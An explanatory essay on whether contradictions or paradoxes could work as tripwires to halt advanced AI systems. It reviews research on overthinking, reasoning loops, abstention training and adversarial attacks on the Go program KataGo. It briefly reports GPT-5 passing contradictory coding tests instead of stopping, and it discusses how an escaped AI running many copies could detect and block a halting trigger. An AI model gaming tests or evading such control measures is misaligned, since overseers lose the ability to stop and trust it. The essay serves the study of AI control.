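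Results from related tasks suggest that stronger models are more likely to report a conflict, though they don't always do so. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 could follow an argument into a contradiction without accepting the false premise behind it, while GPT-5 often found a way to pass contradictory coding tests instead of stopping. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests models with questions that misdescribe a picture. When a question gave the wrong colour for a train, GPT-5.4 corrected it, but the older GPT-4o answered as if the description were right.

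In two other examples, GPT-5.4 answered the main question using the false description without correcting it, while Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out the error. Models were especially likely to leave mistakes about location uncorrected, perhaps because these made little difference to what the user wanted to know. People do the same when a friend asks about "the café on the left" and the café is on the right. A helpful assistant shouldn't stop for every slip, so when a model doesn't mention a planted contradiction, the operator can't tell whether it failed to detect it or treated it as unimportant.

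Paradoxes don't seem to have stopped the commercial models of 2025 from replying either. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models fifty impossible tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that this is obviously false. Each task ended by asking the model to reflect on whether the puzzle caused "any internal sense of conflict or dissonance". Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for self-awareness, and the scores were higher when the tested model had first received instructions to focus on its own attention.

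Berg and colleagues studied how models describe themselves and did not score whether the replies made sense, so their results can't show how well the models handled the tasks. A reply that describes inner conflict is also weak evidence of a breakdown, because the question asked for that kind of description. The model had to be working to read the paradox, follow the instruction at the end and write something relevant about itself.

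## Do paradoxes make reasoning models run on without answering?

A reasoning model may write anywhere from a few lines to many thousands before it answers, so training models to reason at length seemed to bring back the problem of a computer that never finishes. In 2025 researchers found simple questions that caused a mild form of this problem, even though they contained no paradox.

### Questions with a missing premise

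Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models questions that nobody could answer because necessary information was missing. They made the questions in several ways:

| Source | Questions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 50 | Ask for the value of, say, ln(a + b) without giving a or b |
| SVAMP (elementary-school problems) | 300 | Attach the question from one problem to the text of another |
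| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 582 | Remove one number |
| MATH 500 (competition problems) | 58 | Remove one necessary premise by hand |

One SVAMP problem describes how many cookies Paco ate, but the question is how many pencils "she" has. People checked the altered GSM8K problems and threw out any that still had an answer.

The right response to such a question is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the question can't be answered as put. These are the results for the GSM8K problems, with the average length of replies in tokens:

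| Model | Sound question | Premise missing | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The first two are ordinary language models and the other three are reasoning models. When a premise was missing, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.6 times as much and abstained about a third as often as GPT-4o. But o1 also wrote more than twice as much, and it abstained more often than GPT-4o, so long reasoning doesn't always end in a made-up answer. The ordinary models were also unreliable. On the competition problems, GPT-4o abstained only 15.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for o1.

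When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and then answered 2.

Many of the models wrote almost immediately that the question might be flawed. Fan and colleagues divided the written reasoning into steps and had GPT-4o look for any doubt about whether the question had an answer. On the GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of cases, on average at the second step. Instead of stopping, it reread the question, suggested what the user might have meant, questioned that reading and tried another. It used the word "but" about 49 times per reply, compared with 7 for sound questions.

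### Conditions that contradict each other

The missing-premise results can't show that paradoxes make models run on, because a missing premise leaves a problem with many possible answers, while a contradiction leaves it with none. If a question about how far James runs in a week leaves out the length of each sprint, any length fits the rest of the problem, and a model can get an answer by assuming one. If the question gives two different lengths for the same sprint, no answer fits, and the model has to reject something it was told.

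Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, included real contradictions. One of their problems says that 10% of the books in a library are in German, and later that 20% are. They made four kinds of flawed problem. The first contains a premise that conflicts with another, and the second a false conclusion that conflicts with the premises. The remaining two contain a mistake in a worked solution. They also tried adding an instruction to check the premises for errors. On their easiest problems, which also came from GSM8K, the average replies had these lengths in tokens:

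| Model | Sound | Flawed | Flawed, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 195 | 219 | 278 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 414 | 669 | 494 |
| o3-mini | 328 | 1,279 | 1,023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 956 | 2,590 | 1,014 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1,529 | 3,629 | 1,776 |

DeepSeek-R1's replies became 2.7 times as long, almost the same increase as for missing premises. But these averages combine all four kinds of flaw, so contradictions could have had a larger or smaller effect than mistakes in worked solutions. Some of the extra length is also harmless, because explaining what is wrong with a question takes more words than answering a sound one.

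The last column shows an obstacle for anyone who wants to use this effect as an attack. One added instruction brought DeepSeek-R1's output almost back to its normal length. With it, the model also pointed out the error in 67.7% of flawed problems across all difficulty levels, up from 19.6%. The instruction shortened o3-mini's output much less, but an operator can easily add it to every request.

A long output also doesn't by itself show that a contradiction caused it. In the chain experiment by Islam and colleagues, Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its token limit about as often on long chains without a contradiction as on contradictory ones.

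### Why a model goes round in circles

A long reply may still be making progress, but a looping model writes the same thing again and again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or parts of words at least 20 times. They used well-posed problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest.

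Loops depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its replies. Its developers had trained it on reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, a method called distillation, but QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. If the smaller model had learned perfectly from the larger one, it would not have looped so much more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect learning.

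They describe two ways in which this could cause loops. The first begins when the right next step is hard to recognise but going back over old ground is easy. Suppose the training text goes back with probability p and otherwise takes the right step. If the model can't tell the right step from n − 1 others, the best it can do is to divide the remaining probability equally:

- Going back: p
- Each possible next step: (1 − p)/n

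With p = 0.3 and n = 5, going back has a probability of 30% and each of the five possible next steps has 14%. The training text usually moved forward, but at temperature zero the model always goes back, because that is the most probable single choice. It then reaches the same choice again.

In the second kind of loop, the model moves forward but repeats a mistake. One AIME problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error that led to a contradiction, then started again several times, making the same error and reaching the same contradiction each time. Of the cases here, this most closely resembles the computers in the old stories, but the problem was sound and the contradiction came from the model's own mistake.

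A higher temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models' replies remained longer than their teacher's. The added randomness can get a model out of a loop without making it better at choosing the right step.

Self-doubt is another cause. For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues wrote 700 problems likely to produce loops, such as dividing numbers to hundreds of decimal places or working out who is lying in a circle of people who talk about each other. Some loops repeated digits and others repeated statements. The statement loops often followed a burst of sentences beginning with "but" or "wait", in which the model repeatedly expressed doubt about its work and tried again. The ideas began to repeat before the wording did. Once the wording repeated too, the model's attention shifted toward the repeated text it had just written, which made further repetition more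 likely.

In one such loop, Qwen3-8B wrote that there seemed to be no solution, but "the problem says there is one", so it must have made a mistake. That reasoning is sensible if the problem is consistent, but if the problem is contradictory, it sends the model back to look for an error that isn't there.

Training can encourage this habit. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and receives a reward for correct answers. If every training problem has an answer, saying that there is none never earns a reward. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, measured the effect with impossible problems, such as mazes with every route blocked and mathematics problems with contradictory conditions. They gave Llama3-8B two kinds of training:

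| Training | Solvable problems answered correctly | Impossible problems identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 34.6% |
| Solvable problems only | 39.6% | 4.1% |
| Both kinds, with a penalty for wrongly calling a problem impossible | 40.1% | 46.3% |

Peng and colleagues found that training a model only on solvable problems more than doubled its score on them but almost destroyed its ability to recognise impossible ones. Adding impossible problems to the training prevented this loss without lowering the score on solvable ones. The study measured answers, not length, but a model that never answers "impossible" has one less way to end its reasoning.

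The tendency to run on also spreads through distillation. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to the impossible formulas. Afterwards it wrote longer replies to grade-school problems, especially those with a missing premise, and abstained less often.

### Training a model to stop

If models detect the flaw and carry on, developers can train them to act on what they detect. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises. After this training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained on 63.6% of them, up from 21.1%. But it detected the problem in 77.8%, so it still answered some questions it had identified as faulty.

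Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model judges it unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and say so. The training rewards replies that match the verdict and deducts a point for abstaining on a sound question. After this training, the models abstained in nearly 100% of cases where they had detected a missing premise.

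Deciding early whether a problem can be answered works well when a number is missing, because a careful reader can notice that before doing any calculation. It may work less well for contradictions. If a problem gives a long chain of rules and denies one step, the conflict appears only when someone works through the chain, and by then the model has already classified the problem as answerable.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, let the model begin reasoning and penalise what it writes after it notices the gap. Their reward, called SURE, is

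reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Accuracy is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It receives about 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences and about 0.63 if it stops after 40.

They trained four small models this way and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. The table gives the average number of tokens in the reasoning:

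| Reward used in training | Unanswerable | Answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy minus a penalty for length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models abstain more often when they should. A simple length penalty cut token use the most but made answers to sound questions worse. SURE more than halved the reasoning on unanswerable questions, making it shorter than the reasoning on answerable ones. This is roughly how people behave: in a web experiment with usable results from 83 participants, Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear difference between the time people spent on answerable and unanswerable questions.

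Shorter reasoning isn't always better, however. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites evidence that a model's second thoughts mostly confirm what it has already written. But some second thoughts correct mistakes. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to keep those and remove the rest. It rewards the part of a solution that leads to a correct answer and penalises any later part that abandons it. With this training, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 55.7% to 59.5%.

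The model's correct solutions were longer than under a standard method, and they contained about twice as many places where the model detected and resolved a contradiction in its own work (0.92 per solution, against 0.47). Training a model to stop at the first contradiction would therefore remove one of the ways it finds its own errors.

### Newer models

Small open models still showed the effect in 2026, but less strongly. Before extra training, the four models in the SURE experiment wrote about 20% more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, compared with 165% more for DeepSeek-R1 on the altered GSM8K problems. Part of the difference probably comes from the SURE prompt, which included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop as soon as the model found that it was.

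Commercial models rarely got stuck in loops even in 2025. On problems that Duan and colleagues designed to cause loops, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 repeated statements in 44.9% of its replies at a medium temperature. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with extended reasoning turned on, did so in 0.29%, or two replies in 700. They repeated digits more often, in 4–5% of replies, but long calculations caused those loops.

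Some models released in 2026 even reason less as problems get harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed, it used an average of 101,700 tokens at the lowest level and 73,900 at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31,300 to 19,900. The most likely explanation is that the models abandon unpromising approaches sooner. The problems were hard but not contradictory, and 73,900 tokens is still a lot to use on a wrong answer. But an unsolvable problem is less likely to keep a model running if the model gives up sooner on harder problems. None of these studies tested how long the strongest models of late 2026 would reason about a contradiction.

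### A delay and a bill

A breaking tripwire based on this effect would need the model to go on forever, but developers limit how much it can write. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a model had to find its way across grids with no obstacles. On some, it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid route. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each such failure would cost 32 cents, and the extra reasoning that flawed premises caused in DeepSeek-R1 would cost less than two cents per question.

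Software can also intervene before a model reaches the limit. Duan and colleagues trained a simple program to read a model's internal numbers after each sentence and add up signs of an approaching loop. Across eight models, it flagged 64–76% of statement loops, typically more than a thousand tokens before the repetition began, but it also flagged 24–34% of normal replies. When it predicted a loop, the software could insert an instruction to conclude and answer. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model then finished its reasoning in 88% of cases, compared with 80% when the software waited for the text to repeat.

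They counted how often the reasoning finished, not whether the answer was right. This matters if the model controls anything. A model that is ordered to answer after repeating the same reasoning about an impossible question may guess, and if it is an agent, it may act on the guess. The operator who planted the paradox would have caused a short delay followed by an unpredictable action. Developers can avoid this by having the software report that time ran out.

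An attacker could still waste a public service's computing time by sending many such questions, until the company limited the attacker's use. But an escaped AI could set its own limits, and if it ran as many copies, a puzzle that delayed one copy would not delay the others.

Ordinary users would trigger the same weakness every day, because people innocently leave things out and contradict themselves. Gu and colleagues give the example of patients who ask for medical advice without mentioning a key symptom or a drug they are taking. A model that reasons three times as long and then invents the missing fact is slow, expensive and possibly dangerous. Keeping this weakness as a way to interrupt an AI system would mean accepting those failures for a delay of a few minutes.

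The content of the written reasoning could be a more useful signal than its length, since hard problems and long calculations also produce long replies. DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote within a few steps that the question might have no answer, even when its final reply didn't mention this. A monitor that read the reasoning could then stop the model and ask the user what was missing. But the 95.5% figure covers only faulty questions, so an operator would first have to measure how often the same doubt appears in the model's reasoning about sound ones.

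## Do such weaknesses last as systems become more capable?

A tripwire that relied on DeepSeek-R1's habit of overthinking flawed questions would have worked on later models only if they shared the habit, and the small open models of 2026 overthought such questions much less. A tripwire for a future superintelligence would have to keep working through many more changes of that kind.

### Practice with ordinary conflicts

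Ordinary work contains so many contradictions that developers can hardly avoid training their systems to cope with them. This is a good reason to expect that capable systems won't break, but a weaker reason to expect that they will report a conflict. Users notice a crash, but they may never notice that an assistant has silently picked one of two conflicting dates. Training can even make systems worse at detecting conflicts, as Peng and colleagues found when they trained a model only on solvable problems.

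The argument also applies only to conflicts that people commonly produce. Customers rarely write statements that refer in a circle to each other's truth, and the models Bae tested did badly on those. Unusual contradictions could stay difficult for years, although the models Bae tested mostly gave wrong answers instead of stopping.

### Knowing about a flaw

Casper thinks a system could overcome some weaknesses just by learning about them. Suppose a system behaves well because it believes it may be in a simulation. If it later suspects that its developers planted this belief to control it, it can revise the belief. He expects a system that understands decision theory well to be better at this.

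But two of his own examples show that an agent can understand a flaw and still act on it. In the first, Newcomb's problem, a predictor that has read the agent's code puts $1,000 in Box B, and puts $1,000,000 in Box A only if it predicts that the agent will take only Box A. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them. The predictor foresaw this and left Box A empty.

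The agent may know all of this, but its knowledge helps only if it can change itself before the prediction. At that point, it would choose to rewrite its code so that it took only Box A. After the prediction, taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better whatever Box A contains, so it takes both.

The second example involves evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. A blackmailer who is never wrong tells an agent following this theory that either it will send him $100 or it has a defect that will harm it later, but not both. Paying can't remove the defect, but it would be evidence that the agent doesn't have it, so the agent pays. Casper points out that even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't prevent this.

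Neither agent believes a contradiction, and a weakness to contradictions looks easier to correct than theirs. A system that detects a conflict between two of its stored statements can stop relying on one of them, and a system that detects that it gets stuck on paradoxes can set itself a time limit. But language models don't always act on what they detect, as DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions with missing premises showed.

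### Successors

A system could also escape a weakness by building a new system without it. Casper argues that an agent can find the mistakes in any useful decision theory by applying that theory to the question of which theory to use. An agent that expected its theory to fail on a problem would switch to another theory before facing it. If developers had implanted the weakness through special training, the system might leave out that training when it built its successor. He concludes that most Achilles heels are "not stable by default" once a system creates successors, though corrigibility and the belief in a simulation may be exceptions.

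The argument about switching theories assumes that the agent foresees the problem, and the replacement theory also has flaws. An evidential agent that switched to causal decision theory would start losing a dollar a round in the game with two boxes. Casper also notes that any agent whose code others can read can be defeated in some situation, since a powerful enough being could destroy every agent that reasons in a given way. A successor will therefore have some weakness, but this helps an operator only if it is the weakness the operator knows about.

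Whether such a weakness lasts depends on where it came from. A successor trained from scratch would probably lack a weakness that developers had implanted separately. If the weakness came from the ordinary training method, a successor trained the same way could easily develop it again.

In his summary of the nine weaknesses, Casper marks four as particularly likely not to last and warns that any of the other five could also disappear. Two of the four, the belief in a simulation and the traps that exploit proofs, are among the three he considered promising for containment. Another of the four is the avoidance of priors, which could leave an agent with contradictory beliefs about the envelopes.

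### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best evidence that a weakness can persist in a very capable system comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches through possible sequences of moves before each move, and plays better when it searches more.

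Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, but a simple rule against passing too soon stopped it completely. They then trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and captured the whole ring:

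| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, but the attack clearly still worked against a very deep search.

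The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often that estimate fell only one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The old attacker won none of 50 games against a version from the following May that used only a little search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 steps per move.

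Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They examined newer versions of KataGo with more training on ring positions, put another version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a program with a different kind of network. The original attack won few or no games against any of them, so they trained new attackers:

| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
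|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The different network was a transformer, the type used in language models. It learned Go by playing against itself, and it had the blind spot too, although KataGo's developer had suspected that the cause was the way KataGo's usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The transformer is the closest case here to a successor that inherits a flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is responsible.

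According to a comment by KataGo's developer on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these defences, rings are rare in self-play but vary enormously in size, in what lies inside them and in how many moves each side needs to make a capture. Self-play doesn't produce enough of them for the network to learn a general rule, and learning to handle some varieties doesn't teach it to handle the rest. According to an estimate in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, rings originally appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of training games, and the network learned rapidly once the developers raised the share to about that level.

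Another new attack exploited a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The rule almost never affects the best move, and the developer found that KataGo's predictions in the relevant positions were the same whichever version of the rule applied. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but it won less often against deeper search.

In 2026 the KataGo project released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. But better play in ordinary games is weak evidence that the new networks resist attacks, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost 97% of its games against an attacking program that amateurs could beat.

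Researchers have found similar patterns outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut the original attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and almost eliminated the main weakness, but a new attacker found another. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to programs that had learned small games by self-play, and the programs didn't recover with further training. In one poker game, removing moves chosen by the adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as removing moves at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531.

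### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Language models also fail occasionally at things they can usually do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% correctly. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they succeeded on 86% of the groups on average.

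Part of that drop comes from requiring all 16 tries to succeed. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong tries, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Models from competing companies therefore share some narrow weaknesses that nobody deliberately introduced.

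Newer models have fewer of these blind spots. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 49.7% of the groups and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra on 92.4%. The test overstates how often such failures happen in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

### Rare failures without contradictions

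The Go results and the exam support Casper's general hypothesis that a very capable system can fail badly in situations it rarely meets, but they don't show that a contradiction would cause such a failure. Every position in the Go attacks was legal and consistent, and KataGo's error was an ordinary false belief about who was winning. In the exam, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Only 8% came from answering the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise, which are the errors most like overlooking a contradiction.

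The exam results even suggest that lasting weaknesses are unlikely to be in logic. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, but the models almost always got it right. Longer reasoning also helped much more with symbols than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its success rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on groups of mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A contradiction between two written statements is more like the symbolic questions.

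KataGo's developer attributes the blind spot to the rarity of rings in training. By the same reasoning, models should learn to handle most conflicting information, because it is common. This is less certain for unusual forms, such as a long chain of rules with one step denied. As with rings, learning to handle short chains might not be enough to handle every longer or stranger one.

Even a lasting weakness might not stop a system from running. KataGo kept playing with confidence until it lost. Of the 5,823 failed tries in the exam, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% were replies that reached the length limit. Blind spots like these could help someone defeat a system in a contest or trick it into giving something up, but they wouldn't switch it off.

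### Testing a secret trigger

Even if developers found a paradox that stopped their system, using it as a last defence would require it to be reliable, rare enough not to interrupt ordinary work, and unknown to the system.

Showing that a trigger is reliable takes a lot of testing. If it works 300 times out of 300, its owners can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, but only under the conditions they tested. Small changes to a question can affect the result. When one of the twelve best models in the exam failed on a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on every try. The owners would therefore need to test the trigger in many wordings, in different languages, and in the middle of long tasks.

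They would also have to check that nothing similar appears by accident. If a system handles a billion messages a day and one in a million contains something close enough to the trigger, it will stop a thousand times a day. Casper recommends testing for weaknesses on the kinds of input a system will receive in use, which means more tests.

All this testing makes the secret harder to keep. A model doesn't remember a test unless its developers train it on the records, so they could test an isolated copy and delete everything afterwards. But the people who ran the tests would still know the trigger, and outside experts couldn't check the results without learning it too. Kelly and colleagues face a milder version of this problem. They published 112 questions and kept 432 private so that developers couldn't tune models to the whole test, but anyone who tries a private question on a company's model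 has to send it to that company.

If a paradox that could halt an AI system leaked, it would probably stop working, because developers need little computing to train a system to resist a known attack. Across the nine rounds in Tseng and colleagues' study, finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Anthropic could safely publish its test string because a built-in stop mechanism responds to it, but a paradox has no such mechanism behind it.

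The owners could instead look for a whole family of triggers, publish a few examples and keep the rest secret. The Go results make this more plausible, since training KataGo on some rings left it open to others. But the researchers found each new attack by repeatedly running the current version of their target, which nobody could do with an escaped AI. Its developers could search for a trigger in a copy of the version that escaped, if they still have one, but the escaped system may have changed since. When Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against an early version of KataGo, it did poorly against later ones. Their strongest attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against one other superhuman program and 3.5% against another.

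The owners might also get only one chance to use such a weakness. If an escaped AI runs as many copies and one stops, the others can look up what it read last and block that text.
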